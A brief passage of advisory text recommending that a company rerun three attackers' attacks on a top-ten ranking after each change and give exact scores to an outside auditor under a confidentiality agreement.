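After each change, the company should rerun all three attackers' attacks. These should include attacks by an evader who tries to keep the top-ten list unchanged and by one who tries to scramble it. If an outside auditor later needs exact scores, the company can provide them under a confidentiality agreement without showing them to customers.
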